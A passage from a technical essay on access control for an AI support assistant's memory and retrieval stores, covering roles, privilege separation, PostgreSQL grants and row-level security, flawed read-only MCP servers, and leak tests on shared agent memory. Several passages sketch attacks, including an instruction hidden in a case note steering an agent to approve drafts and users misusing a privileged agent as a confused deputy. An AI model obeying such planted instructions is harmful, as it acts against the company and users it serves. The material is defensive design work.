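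These arguments are strong for case notes and for services with many tenants. However, attributes and relationships also let more people control access, sometimes without anyone noticing. Under the editor rule above, anyone who can change an employee's region in the personnel database can change which articles she may edit. If articles inherit write access from their folders, anyone who can move an article to another folder can change who may write to it. The company then has to protect its personnel records and folder structure as carefully as its access rules.

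Roles are easier to audit than attribute rules, at least while there are few roles. To find out who can approve article changes, an auditor reads the list of editors. With attribute rules, she has to evaluate the rule for every employee, and the answer may be different after office hours. Sandhu and colleagues say it should be about as easy to list a role's permissions as its members. They contrast this with Unix groups, where finding out what a group may do generally means searching every file.

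Some products with roles fall short of this. The 2001 proposal requires products to list a role's members but makes listing its permissions optional, because many well-accepted systems could not do it. A company should check that a product can list a role's permissions before buying it. Otherwise, an auditor can find out who the editors are but not what they may change.

The company can combine the methods by using roles as an outer limit and conditions to narrow it:

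$$\text{allow}(s, op, ob) \iff \underbrace{\exists\, r \in \text{roles}(s) : \big((op, \text{type}(ob)),\, r\big) \in PA}_{\text{the role permits this kind of action}} \;\wedge\; \underbrace{\text{cond}_{op}\big(\text{user}(s),\, ob\big)}_{\text{the conditions hold for this object}}$$

To approve a draft, a user must have the editor role. She must also belong to the draft's tenant and region and must not have written the draft. Because tenant and region are checked separately from the role, five roles are enough for all 40 tenants. If a clerk enters the wrong region for a customer, the customer still cannot approve anything, because the customer role does not include approval. The same mistake in an editor's record could give the editor access to the wrong region's drafts, but not the ability to change access rules.

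This hybrid fits the original model well. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's model, having the right role is necessary for an action but not sufficient. They give the example of a trainee supervisor who holds the supervisor role with some of its powers withheld. An archived NIST page also mentions work on revising the role standard to combine the advantages of roles and attributes.

### Roles in shared-memory systems

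Software for running several agents has mostly lacked controls of this kind. Du finds that current frameworks either share all memory, which leaks private information, or give each agent a closed store, which prevents agents from learning from one another. Du calls access control lists for shared memory "a natural but unexplored solution" and suggests, for example, that a project manager's agent could see summaries of a developer's work without the code. "Unexplored" is slightly overstated, because Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025) had already designed a system with private and shared stores in *Collaborative Memory*, using a graph to record which users may work with which agents.

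*Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (Pedada, Dhavala and Patil, 2026) describes a deployed platform with explicit roles. Its agents build dashboards and reports, and each workspace saves the instructions, data descriptions, tool settings and output rules that later sessions need. Owners have full control of a workspace. Stewards can edit its reports and instructions. Viewers can ask questions in a read-only mode and load the workspace with their own data, but cannot modify the original. Edits go into a separate draft, and the published version changes only when someone publishes the draft.

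Viewers roughly correspond to customers in the router company's matrix. Stewards are more powerful than its editors, because the instructions they can change become part of the system prompt in every later session. The three roles don't include an approver separate from the author, so the design protects a workspace against outsiders better than against a careless steward. The experiments compare memory designs by task completion and cost, and do not test whether a viewer can bypass the restrictions.

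Other designs add finer levels. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) builds and tests a service that requires a caller to have a minimum trust level before moving a memory from one agent to another.

*GateMem* (2026) measured how well models enforce roles themselves, using 91 long simulated episodes set in hospitals, offices, schools and households. An episode has 13.4 principals and 11.6 roles on average, so almost every principal has a separate role. The assistant receives the requester's identity and the policy, and must decide what to reveal. A response counts as a violation if it leaks protected information or neither refuses nor redacts.

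With the full history in its context, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 violated the access rules in 10.4% of the medical tests and 33.9% of the office tests. Adding the requester's identity and the access policy to an ordinary retrieval system reduced violations in the medical tests from 25.0% to 10.9%, but the share of legitimate medical questions the system answered properly fell from 64.8% to 37.1%.

These tests cover reading, but a rule about writing would also depend on the model's judgement if it existed only in the prompt. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but *AIM* (2026) avoids relying on the model for this decision by enforcing ownership in the retrieval index, so a search on behalf of one user cannot return another user's private memories.

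### Whether an agent should have its own role

The review agent has its own row in the matrix. The company could instead give it the role of whoever starts it. This would be convenient because administrators would have nothing new to define and the agent could do whatever its user's task requires.

An editor's role includes far more permissions than the agent needs. If a customer hides an instruction in a case note, and the agent reads the note while it has an editor's permissions, the instruction could lead it to approve a pending draft, and the approval would be logged under the editor's name. Borrowing an editor's role also conflicts with the purpose of the role model. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's example, a doctor cannot pass her right to prescribe to a nurse, and an editor who lends her role to a program makes the same kind of transfer.

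*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving agents roles of their own. A role sets the upper limit on what an agent may do, and within that limit the agent receives only the tools for its current step. An agent with the paper's example role, DataReader, cannot use a tool that writes or sends messages, even if its plan mistakenly includes one. Logs can also link each action to the role behind it. The paper is a design guide and does not measure how many attacks this would stop. At the time it was written, CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, could restrict tools for each task but had no such roles.

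In their example, a planning agent chooses the role for each task, and the system then checks the task's tools against that role's permissions. The check prevents a DataReader from writing, but it does not prevent a manipulated planner from choosing a more powerful role. Administrators should therefore decide in advance which roles an agent can receive, just as they do for employees.

Permissions should name the data an agent may change as well as the tools it may use. An "update record" tool might work on both case notes and articles, so an agent with permission to use it could change either. *AC4A* (2026) defines agents' permissions over resources, such as a particular calendar, and applies them whether the agent works through an API or a web browser. It does not prescribe what the permissions should be, so the company would still need its matrix.

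Giving an agent its own role is not enough when it serves users with different permissions. An agent that serves both customers and support workers needs access to whatever either group might ask for, so a customer could use it to reach notes that she cannot open herself. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a highly privileged program that a less privileged user leads into misusing its access. The system therefore has to consider both the user's permissions and the agent's. The base RBAC model cannot represent this because each session belongs to exactly one user.

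Agents also complicate separation of duty. If the review agent and the editor count as two users, an editor can tell the agent to draft a change and then approve it herself. The system records different users as author and approver, although one person made both decisions. The company can prevent this by recording who instructed the agent and barring that person from approving the result.

Using a second agent as the approver has a different weakness, because a hostile passage that misleads the authoring agent may well mislead the approver too if both run on the same model. Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend dividing a task between people with different skills or divergent interests, who are less likely to collude, but two agents on the same model have the same skills.

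## Separate routes and credentials for querying and writing

Under the permission matrix, the answering service may search the index but not change it. That limit has little effect if the service signs in to the database with an account that can delete the whole index. A program proves its identity with a credential, such as a password or an access key, and anyone who takes over the program or copies the credential gains all the rights that the credential carries. With privilege separation, each program has a credential that covers only its own job and runs separately from the others so that it cannot use their credentials.

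### From least privilege to privilege separation

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), listed least privilege among eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. They argued that it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. If only the ingestion service can change the router company's index, engineers who find a false chunk can start by examining that service.

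Privilege separation, which splits a program into parts with different rights, is an application of least privilege. It is easily confused with "separation of privilege", another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, which calls for a lock that needs two keys, like a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single accident or deception can open it. The rule that an editor cannot approve her own draft follows this second principle.

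Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split a large existing program, OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. The server side of OpenSSH needs the powers of the superuser, the account that can do anything on a Unix machine, because it has to check passwords and open terminals for users. Before the split, it kept those powers for the whole connection, so a bug almost anywhere in the code could give an attacker the machine. Provos and colleagues divided the work between a privileged process, called the monitor, and an unprivileged child:

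1. When a connection arrives, the monitor starts a child process that has no special rights and can see only an empty folder.
2. The child handles all the network traffic, including anything an attacker sends.
3. When the child needs something privileged, such as a password check, it sends the monitor a request.
4. The monitor compares the request with a short list of those allowed at that stage of the login. It accepts some requests only once, and it shuts down if the child makes one that is not allowed.
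5. After the user logs in, a new child takes over with that user's ordinary rights.

The design of the requests matters as much as the split. For example, the child sends the monitor data and gets back a signature, but never receives the server's private key. An attacker who controls the child might obtain a signature but cannot steal the key.

Separating privileges in OpenSSH required changing about 950 of its 44,000 lines and adding some 3,000 new ones. Afterwards two-thirds of the code, counting outside libraries, ran without special privileges. Provos and colleagues inferred that about two-thirds of future bugs would no longer give an attacker extra privileges, but this assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. Their better evidence is that the separation would have contained five real security holes, including some that nobody knew about when they wrote it. An attacker could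 exploit three of the five without logging in. One was in a compression library, so no review of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. The slowdown was negligible, with a typical login taking 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

### Queries that change nothing

Bertrand Meyer proposed a related division inside programs. As *Command Query Separation* (2005) describes it, a query returns a result and leaves the system's observable state unchanged, while a command changes the state and returns nothing. Programmers can then use queries anywhere and in any order, and need to be careful only with commands.

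HTTP makes a similar distinction. The current standard, edited by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), classes some methods as safe. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026) restate in *The HTTP QUERY Method* that a client using a safe method neither requests nor expects any change to the resource. GET is safe, but POST may not be.

Searching by embedding has fitted this scheme badly because a GET request normally carries the search in the web address, and the standard recommends only that software support addresses of at least 8,000 bytes. According to Cisco's *Securing Vector Databases*, OpenAI's embeddings contain more than 1,500 numbers. At ten characters per number, one embedding would need an address of over 15,000 characters. Developers can send long searches by POST, but then a firewall that checks only the method cannot distinguish a search from a write. QUERY, which became a proposed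 standard in June 2026, solves this because it is a safe method that carries the search in the request body. Where a product supports QUERY, a company could allow only GET and QUERY requests to its search service.

A request labelled as safe can still change data. Rose (2017), in a mailing-list discussion of the previous HTTP standard, observed that only the client judges whether a request is safe, presumably because it cannot know what the server is doing. A careless developer can, for example, write a GET route that deletes an article. The database can refuse that deletion only if the program's account lacks permission to delete.

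### Splitting the support assistant

Suppose the router company keeps its articles, index, case notes, prompts and access rules in one database. The answering service, the ingestion service and the administrators' tools all sign in with the same account, which owns every table. The answering service is the most exposed of the three because it processes text from any customer who cares to type some. It should therefore have the fewest rights, like the child process in OpenSSH. The company can separate the three routes as follows:

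1. **Query path.** The website passes a question to the answering service, which searches the index and the case notes through an account that can only read.
2. **Write path.** The ingestion service fetches published articles and updates the index. No other service can write to the index, and the ingestion service accepts no connections from the internet.
3. **Administrative path.** Prompts, settings and access rules move to a separate database. Administrators reach it through the company's internal network, and a firewall blocks connections to it from the machines that run the other two services. The administrators' tools send the answering service a copy of the current prompt and settings, so it never needs to connect to that database.

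Saving a case note complicates this arrangement because the answering service does it at the end of a conversation. The company could let the service's account write notes, or it could follow OpenSSH's approach and give the credential for adding notes to a small note service, which takes requests from the answering service. The note service accepts only requests to add a note to the currently open case and contains no code for editing or deleting. This limits where a note can go, but not what a hostile customer might get the assistant to write in it.

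In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, four lines set the rights of the three services:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON chunks, case_notes TO answering;
GRANT INSERT ON case_notes TO note_writer;
GRANT SELECT ON published_articles TO ingestion;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, DELETE ON chunks TO ingestion;
```

`SELECT` lets an account read rows, and `INSERT` lets it add them. PostgreSQL blocks anything these lines don't grant, so the answering account can't add or delete anything, and the note account can't even read the notes it has added. None of the three accounts can remove a table or change its structure. Only the table's owner and superusers can do that, so no service should sign in as the owner.

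The database enforces these limits on every request from the answering service, even when a customer has manipulated the model making the request. However, the limits apply to whole tables, so the answering account can read every customer's notes. Restricting it to the current customer's notes requires row-level rules.

### Read-only access in commercial products

According to Microsoft's *Connect to Azure AI Search using keys*, its hosted search service has two kinds of key. An admin key lets its holder read and write all content, while a query key lets its holder only search and look up documents in an index. Each search service has two admin keys and can have up to 50 query keys. The answering service would use a query key.

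With keys, the ingestion service has to use an admin key, which can also delete the index, because a query key does not allow it to add and remove chunks. Azure's roles divide these powers more finely, and Microsoft recommends them over keys, although keys remain the default. ScyllaDB, a distributed database that supports vector search, makes a similar division with ordinary database permissions, as described in its *Vector and Text Search Security*.

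| Job | Azure key | Azure role | ScyllaDB permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the content | Query key | Search Index Data Reader | `SELECT` |
| Add or change content | Admin key | Search Index Data Contributor | `MODIFY` |
| Create or delete an index | Admin key | Search Service Contributor | `ALTER` |

Azure's roles let the ingestion service load documents without letting it delete the index or, according to Microsoft, retrieve an admin key. A developer with the Search Service Contributor role can create and delete indexes but cannot load documents or search them. By default, each role applies to every index in the service. An administrator must use command-line tools to restrict a role to one index, because Azure's web portal doesn't offer the option.

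ScyllaDB checks permissions before a query reaches the machines that hold the vector index. Those machines have their own account, which can read the data needed to build the index but cannot modify it. An attacker who took over the machines might distort search results but could not use that account to alter the company's stored text. Unlike PostgreSQL, ScyllaDB has no separate permission for adding data. Its `MODIFY` permission also covers updates and deletions, so the note service could not have an account that only adds.

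Developers can split hosted agent memory in the same way. For example, they could give an answering agent read-only access to one of Anthropic's memory stores and a maintenance agent write access.

### What a thief gains from each credential

Before separation, all of the router company's programs use the owner's account, so a thief can do the same damage by stealing the credential from any of them. Separation makes the damage depend on whose credential she steals.

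| Stolen credential | Can read | Can add or change | Can delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared account, before separation | Everything | Everything, including prompts and access rules | Any entry or whole table |
| Answering service | Index and all case notes | Nothing | Nothing |
| Note service | Nothing | New notes on any case | Nothing |
| Ingestion service | Published articles and index | Index content | Any chunk |
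| Administrator | Settings, access rules and logs | Roles, access rules, prompts and settings, and through them anything else | Potentially everything |

The separation mainly improves integrity. A thief with the answering service's credential can no longer change the returns policy but can still read every case note. The table also shows where a limit is enforced only in a program's code. The note service restricts each note to the open case, but the database does not, so a thief who bypasses the service can add notes to any case.

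Some invented numbers show how much the split might help. Suppose the answering service has a 5% chance of leaking its credential in a given year, and the ingestion service and the administrators' tools have a 1% chance each, all independently. With a shared account, the chance that a thief gains control of the index is

$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \approx 6.9\%$$

After separation, only the last two credentials would let her do it, and the chance falls to $1 - 0.99^2 \approx 2.0\%$. Most of the improvement comes from taking write access away from the most exposed program.

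Taking over the answering service is worse than stealing its credential, because the attacker could then send customers any answer she wanted and submit false notes to the note service. But she could not alter the articles or the index. Once the company removed her and deleted the notes from that period, the assistant would answer correctly again.

The ingestion service remains a serious weakness because anyone who controls it can rewrite the whole index. It also processes outside text, and code that does this has bugs. Trail of Bits found two bugs in the routines Ask Astro used to tidy up GitHub discussions, and these bugs let a commenter forge an entire thread. The company could split the service again, into one process that parses documents and has no database credential, and a smaller one that checks the resulting chunks and writes them. An attacker who used a bug to take control of the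 parser would then not gain the right to delete chunks. She could still submit false ones, so the smaller process would have to accept chunks only for the article the company had just published.

### One credential behind several services

Separation often fails because two services that look separate still share a credential. On Azure, admin keys and query keys are both strings of 52 random letters and digits, so nobody can tell them apart by sight. If a developer pastes an admin key into the answering service's settings, every search still works. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that people don't notice an unwanted access path in normal use, because normal use doesn't involve trying it. The company has to test for it by attempting a write with the answering service's credential and checking that the search service refuses the write.

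Switching from keys to roles leaves a similar problem if the keys still work. When a request carries both an API key and a role-based identity, the search service uses the key, according to Microsoft. An old admin key left in the settings therefore overrides a read-only role. People with the Search Service Contributor role can also copy the admin keys, so a developer whose role doesn't allow her to load documents can load them with a key. Turning off key authentication prevents both problems, because the service then refuses any data request that includes an API key, according to Microsoft's *Enable or disable role-based access control in Azure AI Search*.

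Even then, Azure's portal has an exception. Owners and Contributors of a search service cannot upload documents from other programs, but they can use the portal's import wizard to create and fill an index. The search service connects to the data with its own rights. An auditor who read only the role descriptions might miss this write path.

A shared credential can threaten availability too. Ask Astro used a cheaper OpenAI model to reword questions and another to answer them. Trail of Bits pointed out that if both used the same API key, an attacker could make the rewording step produce enough text to exhaust an account-wide limit, which would stop the chatbot from answering anyone.

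### A read-only mode in the wrong layer

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (August 2025) described a tool that was meant to be read-only but could delete a database. The tool was an example PostgreSQL server published by Anthropic for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. It was meant to let an agent answer questions from a database without letting it change the data.

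The server ran each query inside a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL blocks all writes until the transaction ends. It then cancelled the transaction and returned the result. But the server accepted several database statements in one request, so a request could end the transaction early and run further statements with all the rights of the server's database account. In a demonstration, Datadog used this to delete every table. Even a chatbot user without direct access to the server could have attacked it by asking the agent to pass the request along.

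The read-only limit depended on the server's code, while the account behind it could have full write access. If the account had only had the `SELECT` privilege, PostgreSQL would have refused the deletion even after the transaction ended. Datadog recommends such an account in every case but found that it would not have fixed everything, because the server reused database connections. One user could change a connection's settings and make other people's queries fail until the connection closed. The full fix was to accept only one statement per request and discard the connection after each use.

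The repair also reached users slowly. A researcher reported the flaw eight days after the server's release in November 2024, and Datadog reported it again in April 2025. Anthropic fixed its source code at the end of May and archived the project, but the packages people downloaded remained unpatched. In August they still had about 22,000 downloads a week. Giving the server a restricted account would have protected a company from unauthorised writes throughout.

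Other MCP servers have had similar faults. NVD's *CVE-2025-59333 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a second server that did not properly enforce its read-only mode. *CVE-2026-85787* concerns a PostgreSQL server from AWS Labs that used a list of forbidden operations to block writes, but the list was missing one. AWS Labs fixed it in June 2026. In both the AWS and Anthropic cases, the fault was in the software in front of the database, and PostgreSQL worked as designed. Forkast reports a weakness in the restricted mode of another product, Postgres MCP Pro, and advises operators to stop treating that mode as a security boundary and to give the server a database role without access to the machine's files.

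These checks still have some value as a second barrier, and they catch honest mistakes. But to block every write, a filter has to recognise all the ways a flexible query language can cause one. Withholding write permission from the account blocks writes without anyone having to list those ways.

### Searches that write

Even a pure search often writes something. The ploeh blog's *Applications and their side effects* (2015) describes audit records as perhaps the most common case that puzzles programmers trying to separate queries from commands, because the law in some fields requires a record of every query. HTTP's definition of a safe method allows this because it covers only what the client requests. The company can handle the log as it handles case notes, with a separate credential that can add records but not change or delete them.

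Caches need more care, because one customer's question can trigger a write that determines what other customers read. Cisco describes a typical RAG system as including a cache of recent model outputs, so that the system doesn't have to generate answers to common questions again. If the router company uses one, anyone who gets the assistant to give a false answer to a common question may have that answer repeated to other customers until the entry expires. The assistant can also keep giving customers a cached answer that they have 30 days to return a router after the ingestion service has updated the index to 14.

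By Meyer's test, such a cache is part of the system's observable state. The company should give it a separate store and credential, so that caching doesn't require giving the answering service write access to the main database. Deleting cached answers whenever the index changes would fix the problem with the old return window. Answers that draw on case notes should stay out of the shared cache. Matching questions too loosely is also a risk. Reschke and colleagues warn that a cache can return the wrong response if it mistakes two different QUERY requests for the same one.

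Usage data raises the same problem if it affects ranking. If the company ranks articles higher when customers open them often, a customer with no write permission could promote an article by opening it repeatedly. Clicks cannot change anyone's answers if the company uses them only for its own reports.

### The price of more parts

The router company began with two services and one database account. It now has three services, an account for each, and a separate database and network route for administrators. Someone has to store the credentials safely and replace them regularly. Azure provides two admin keys so that applications can use one while an administrator replaces the other. If the administrator regenerates both at once, requests using the old keys fail until the company updates its applications.

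Each connection between services also needs protection because, as Trail of Bits warns, every interface between two components introduces its own possible attacks. The note service adds such an interface, so it is worth having only if it stays small enough to review thoroughly. It should also accept as few kinds of request as possible. Provos and colleagues kept the list of requests to their monitor short so that an intruder who had taken over the child process would have less to attack.

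Changes take longer to reach customers, too. An editor who finds a wrong return window cannot correct the index directly and must wait for the ingestion service to run. If customers ask 20 questions a day about returns, a nightly run could mean up to 20 more wrong answers, while an hourly run would mean about one. The company can start a run automatically whenever an editor approves a change, which is safer than letting people write to the index directly. Access changes can also be slow. On Azure, a new role assignment for a service's managed identity may take several hours to take effect.

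Privilege separation slowed OpenSSH only slightly, but it may slow the support assistant more. OpenSSH's two processes run on the same machine and exchange little data, whereas the assistant's services communicate over a network. However, the system saves a note after the customer has her answer, so a short delay in saving it doesn't keep her waiting.

Splitting a system into more processes sometimes adds overhead with little security benefit. Provos and colleagues considered adding a third process to OpenSSH to isolate the encryption code after login. They judged that it would do little for security, because an attacker who had reached that stage could usually run commands as the user anyway, and that it would require more data copying and coordination. Similarly, the router company would gain little from putting search and ranking in separate services if both needed the same read-only access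 to the same tables.

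## Checking authorisation on every route to the store

Even after the split, the answering service's account can read every customer's notes. To confine a request to one customer's notes, the system has to check whether the person asking may read each note, on every route to it. OWASP's rule of checking every request covers this in principle, but developers have enforced a check on one route and left it off another, or placed it after the server had already acted.

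### One check from start to finish

Suppose a support worker corrects note 71, which belongs to case 306. She makes the correction in the case system, the program support workers use to read and edit notes.

1. The case system establishes her identity from the session she opened when she signed in. It ignores any name or role in the request itself, because the sender controls those.
2. It loads the note's scope, the label that says who may see or change the note. According to the database, note 71 belongs to case 306, which is open and assigned to her.
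3. It evaluates the rule. Support workers may update notes on their assigned cases, so the answer is yes.
4. It enforces the answer by saving the correction. If the answer were no, it would refuse and leave the note alone.
5. It logs her identity, the note, the operation and the decision. It logs refusals too, since a run of them may be the first sign that someone is probing the system.

Steps 2 to 4 should run in one database transaction that locks the case record. Otherwise a manager could reassign the case between the check and the save, and the system would save a correction the worker no longer had permission to make.

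A correct rule still gives the wrong result if the system applies it to the wrong person or an outdated scope. If the scope is missing, for example because someone imported the note from an older system, the case system should refuse the request, since it has no basis for allowing it.

### Deciding in one place, enforcing in many

Engineers often put step 3, the decision, and step 4, its enforcement, in separate programs. A *policy decision point* holds the rules and decides, for example, whether a person may update note 71. A *policy enforcement point* sits on a route, sends each request to the decision point and applies the decision. The router company could run one decision service for the case system, the article system and the answering service. It would then change each rule in one place, and an auditor would have one set of rules to read.

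If the decision service fails, every enforcement point has to refuse requests, so one outage stops all writing. Programs can save earlier decisions and reuse them, but then an editor who has left the company may keep her access until the saved decision expires. The decision service also can't protect a route whose code never calls it.

Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, deal with that last problem by keeping the answering agent away from the store. Other agents write labelled memories. A layer outside the agents, called the kernel, searches the store, removes whatever the requesting agent may not see, and puts the rest into the model's context. The agent that answers the user never queries the store, so it can't forget to filter. For a memory $m$ with owner $o$ and sharing policy $s$, the kernel applies this rule to agent $a$:

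$$\text{visible}(m, a) \iff o = a \,\vee\, s = \text{shared}$$

A memory with a missing or malformed policy counts as private. In 450 trials with every memory set to private, the kernel exposed none of them to another agent.

This rule compares agents but not users, so keeping users apart depends on the kernel identifying the right user before it searches. The kernel looks for an identifier attached to the request, then the most recently registered session, then users it has seen before, and finally uses the agent's own identifier. That keeps a personal assistant running, but on a busy support site the most recent session could belong to a different customer. The router company should refuse any request for case notes that arrives without a verified identity. Lum and Zhang also limit their guarantee to visibility, so it does not protect against a false memory that an agent was entitled to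 share.

### Row-level security in PostgreSQL

A company can also enforce access rules inside the database, beneath all the programs that use it. PostgreSQL does this with row-level security, which lets an administrator attach policies to a table. PostgreSQL's *CREATE POLICY* gives each policy up to two conditions. `USING` tests existing rows, and `WITH CHECK` tests rows as they would be after an insertion or update. Updates need both tests because a user may have a right to only one of the old and new versions of a row.

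Suppose support workers may read notes on all their assigned cases but change notes only while a case is open, and each changed note must name the person who changed it. If every worker has her own database account, the company can write:

```sql
ALTER TABLE case_notes ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY read_notes ON case_notes
  FOR SELECT TO support_worker
  USING (case_id IN (SELECT id FROM cases
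                     WHERE worker = current_user));

CREATE POLICY change_notes ON case_notes
  FOR UPDATE TO support_worker
  USING (case_id IN (SELECT id FROM cases
                     WHERE worker = current_user AND is_open))
  WITH CHECK (case_id IN (SELECT id FROM cases
                          WHERE worker = current_user AND is_open)
              AND edited_by = current_user);
```

Here `current_user` is the account that signed in. The `USING` condition on updates stops a worker from editing notes on closed cases or on her colleagues' cases. The `WITH CHECK` condition stops her from moving a note into someone else's case or recording a colleague as its editor.

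If the company left out `WITH CHECK`, PostgreSQL would apply the `USING` condition to the new version too, as Crunchy Data's *Row Security Policies* explains. The worker still couldn't move the note to a stranger's case, but she could enter a colleague's name as the editor. Adding a check on the editor's name to `USING` would not solve this, because nobody could then correct a note that a colleague had edited last.

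Policies add restrictions to the table's ordinary grants, so workers still need the `SELECT` and `UPDATE` privileges. Once row-level security is on, PostgreSQL denies access to rows for any operation that no policy covers, so workers could not delete notes without a third policy.

Two features can weaken the protection without anyone noticing. By default, PostgreSQL allows an operation if any relevant policy allows it, so a broad policy added as a quick fix cancels the narrow ones. Rows must also satisfy any policy marked `RESTRICTIVE`. The table's owner is exempt unless an administrator forces the policies to apply. Otherwise, testing from the owner's account won't show whether the policies work. CedarDB's *Policies (Row Level Security)* describes the same exemption for owners. PostgreSQL superusers are always exempt.

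Most websites sign in to the database with one account for all their users, so `current_user` is the same for everyone. The program therefore has to identify the customer it is serving, normally by setting a variable at the start of each transaction, and the policies compare rows with that variable. This protects customers when a developer forgets to filter a query, but not when an attacker has taken over the answering service, because the attacker can set the variable to any customer. The variable should also expire with the transaction. If it survives on a reused connection, the next customer's search could run under the previous customer's identity.

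### The MemClaw measurements

Few people have published tests of whether a working memory service applies such checks consistently. Margalit and colleagues ran such tests on 30 May 2026 on MemClaw, their own commercial service, in which groups of agents called fleets share memories. They express the property they wanted as an invariant, a condition that must always hold. If the service returns results $r$ to agent $a$, then for every entry $w$

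$$w \in r \implies \text{auth}(a, s_w, G)$$

where $s_w$ is the entry's scope and $G$ is the access policy. In words, an agent receives an entry only if the policy entitles it to see entries with that scope. A scope can cover a single agent, its fleet or the whole tenant. Agents also have trust levels. At level 0 an agent can only read. Level 1 lets it write within its own fleet, level 2 lets it read other fleets' entries, and level 3 lets it write to them.

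The researchers created four fleets of six agents in one tenant. One agent in each fleet wrote two secrets, one for the fleet and one for itself, each with a unique marker that the test program could detect. The program then tried to obtain all eight secrets on behalf of each of the 24 agents, which made 192 probes. The rules allowed 28 of these, because six agents could see each of the four fleet secrets and one agent could see each of the four private ones. Of the 164 forbidden probes, 144 sought another fleet's secret and 20 sought a private secret within the agent's own fleet.

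The program first searched for each secret's wording and asked for results only from the agent's fleet. MemClaw returned the secret in 72 of the 164 forbidden searches (44%) and missed it in four of the 28 allowed ones. At most 20 of the 72 results could have been private secrets from the agent's own fleet, so at least 52 came from another fleet despite the filter. In a separate experiment in the same study, however, agents outside the writer's fleet ran 80 searches with no leaks. The paper does not reconcile the two results.

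When the program instead requested each secret by its identifier, MemClaw returned it in all 164 forbidden cases. This doesn't in itself violate the invariant, because the program used a tenant-wide key, which belongs to no particular agent and by design lets its holder read everything in the tenant. The program was therefore entitled to every entry, whichever agent the researchers meant it to represent. The result does show that a program holding such a key can fetch any entry whose identifier it has.

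The search result shows that the fleet filter was unreliable, but not that a restricted agent could have seen the entries, because those requests also used the tenant-wide key.

To test restricted agents, the researchers issued keys that were each tied to one agent. An agent at trust level 1 used an entry's identifier to request it from another fleet. The policy required level 2, but MemClaw returned the entry, which violated the invariant. MemClaw had identified the agent correctly, because its gateway discards any agent name the sender supplies and inserts the one tied to the key. But the code that fetched entries checked only the tenant, not the agent, its fleet, its trust level or the entry's scope.

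The operators fixed the fault the next day, and the researchers then made 96 more fetches with agents' own keys. All 36 attempts by level-1 agents to fetch another fleet's entries failed, while all 36 by level-2 agents succeeded, as did 12 control fetches within an agent's own fleet. MemClaw now answers a forbidden fetch with "not found", so a caller can't discover which identifiers exist.

With no successes in 36 attempts, the true success rate could statistically still be as high as 9.6%. But when code either compares the fleet or doesn't, a few dozen failed attempts are stronger evidence than that figure implies. The retest did not include search, which is less predictable because ranking affects what appears.

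The invariant also covers only reading. A counterpart for writing has to consider the whole store before and after a request. If agent $a$'s request changes the store from $M$ to $M'$, then for every version of an entry $w$

$$w \in (M \setminus M') \cup (M' \setminus M) \implies \text{auth}_{\text{write}}(a, s_w, G)$$

The agent needs write permission for everything its request removes or adds. An update removes one version and adds another, so the agent needs permission for both, which is why PostgreSQL has a condition for each. Margalit and colleagues report no attempts at forbidden writes, so it is unclear from their study whether a level-1 agent could have changed another fleet's entries.

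*AIM*, the Microsoft memory system that enforces ownership in its index, lets anyone read a public memory but lets only the user who created it update or delete it. A model labels memories as public or private, and the index enforces those labels even when they are wrong. On simulated conversations, the model chose the correct label 96.0% of the time.

The MemClaw results have other limits. The researchers tested their own product, although they reported its faults and published their test program and its records. They worked in a single tenant, so the study provides no evidence about separation between customers, where a failure could do the most harm. Nobody can now repeat the test that exposed the restricted agent's access because the fault is gone, so that finding rests on one dated test and a reading of the code.

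### Corrections that look like duplicates

MemClaw also rejected writes that its access rules allowed. Before saving an entry, it compares the text with existing entries and rejects near-duplicates. A separate program looks for contradictions and marks the older entry as outdated, but it runs only after MemClaw has saved the new one. If a correction changes only "14" to "30" in "Customers have 14 days to return a router", the two entries are almost identical, so the duplicate filter can reject the correction before it is checked for contradictions.

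Margalit and colleagues sent 400 writes in contradictory pairs, and the duplicate filter rejected 206 of the writes. MemClaw marked the older entry as outdated in all 90 pairs where the filter accepted both. Repetitive wording in the test data caused some of the rejections, but the researchers could not tell how many. The rejection rate may be much lower in ordinary use. For entries that state a structured fact, such as the value of a named setting, they suggest checking for contradictions before duplicates or making the duplicate filter more lenient.

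At the router company, this fault would stop an authorised editor from correcting the store, possibly with a message that the entry already exists. A duplicate filter can also leak information. If it rejects a customer's note because it resembles another customer's, she learns that the other note exists. *AIM* avoids this by comparing a private memory only with the same user's private memories. The authorisation check should therefore come before the duplicate search and limit which entries that search covers.

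### Acting before checking

The order of authenticating a client and handling its request matters most when the handling is itself dangerous. *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026), a report from the security firm HiddenLayer, describes a flaw in the Python server of ChromaDB, an open-source vector database with about 13 million downloads a month. A client that creates a collection can choose which embedding model the server uses, and some models come with code that runs when a program loads them. The server loaded the model before authenticating the client.

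An attacker with no account could therefore make the server run code she had chosen. The server rejected her request only after running the code, when she already controlled the server process, along with the stored data and any keys the process could read.

ChromaDB's documentation listed the route as requiring authentication, and the server refused the request. A tester who looked only at the response would have concluded that the check worked. An older version of the route had the same fault, and administrators could not turn that version off, so blocking only the newer one would not have protected them.

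Tonglet traced the flaw to version 1.0.0, and NVD's *CVE-2026-45829 Detail* lists the same first affected version. Version 1.5.8 still had it when HiddenLayer published the report on 18 May 2026, three months after first contacting the developers. Of the ChromaDB servers HiddenLayer found exposed to the internet, 73% ran version 1.0.0 or later. Some may have been unaffected, because ChromaDB also has a Rust server without the flaw.

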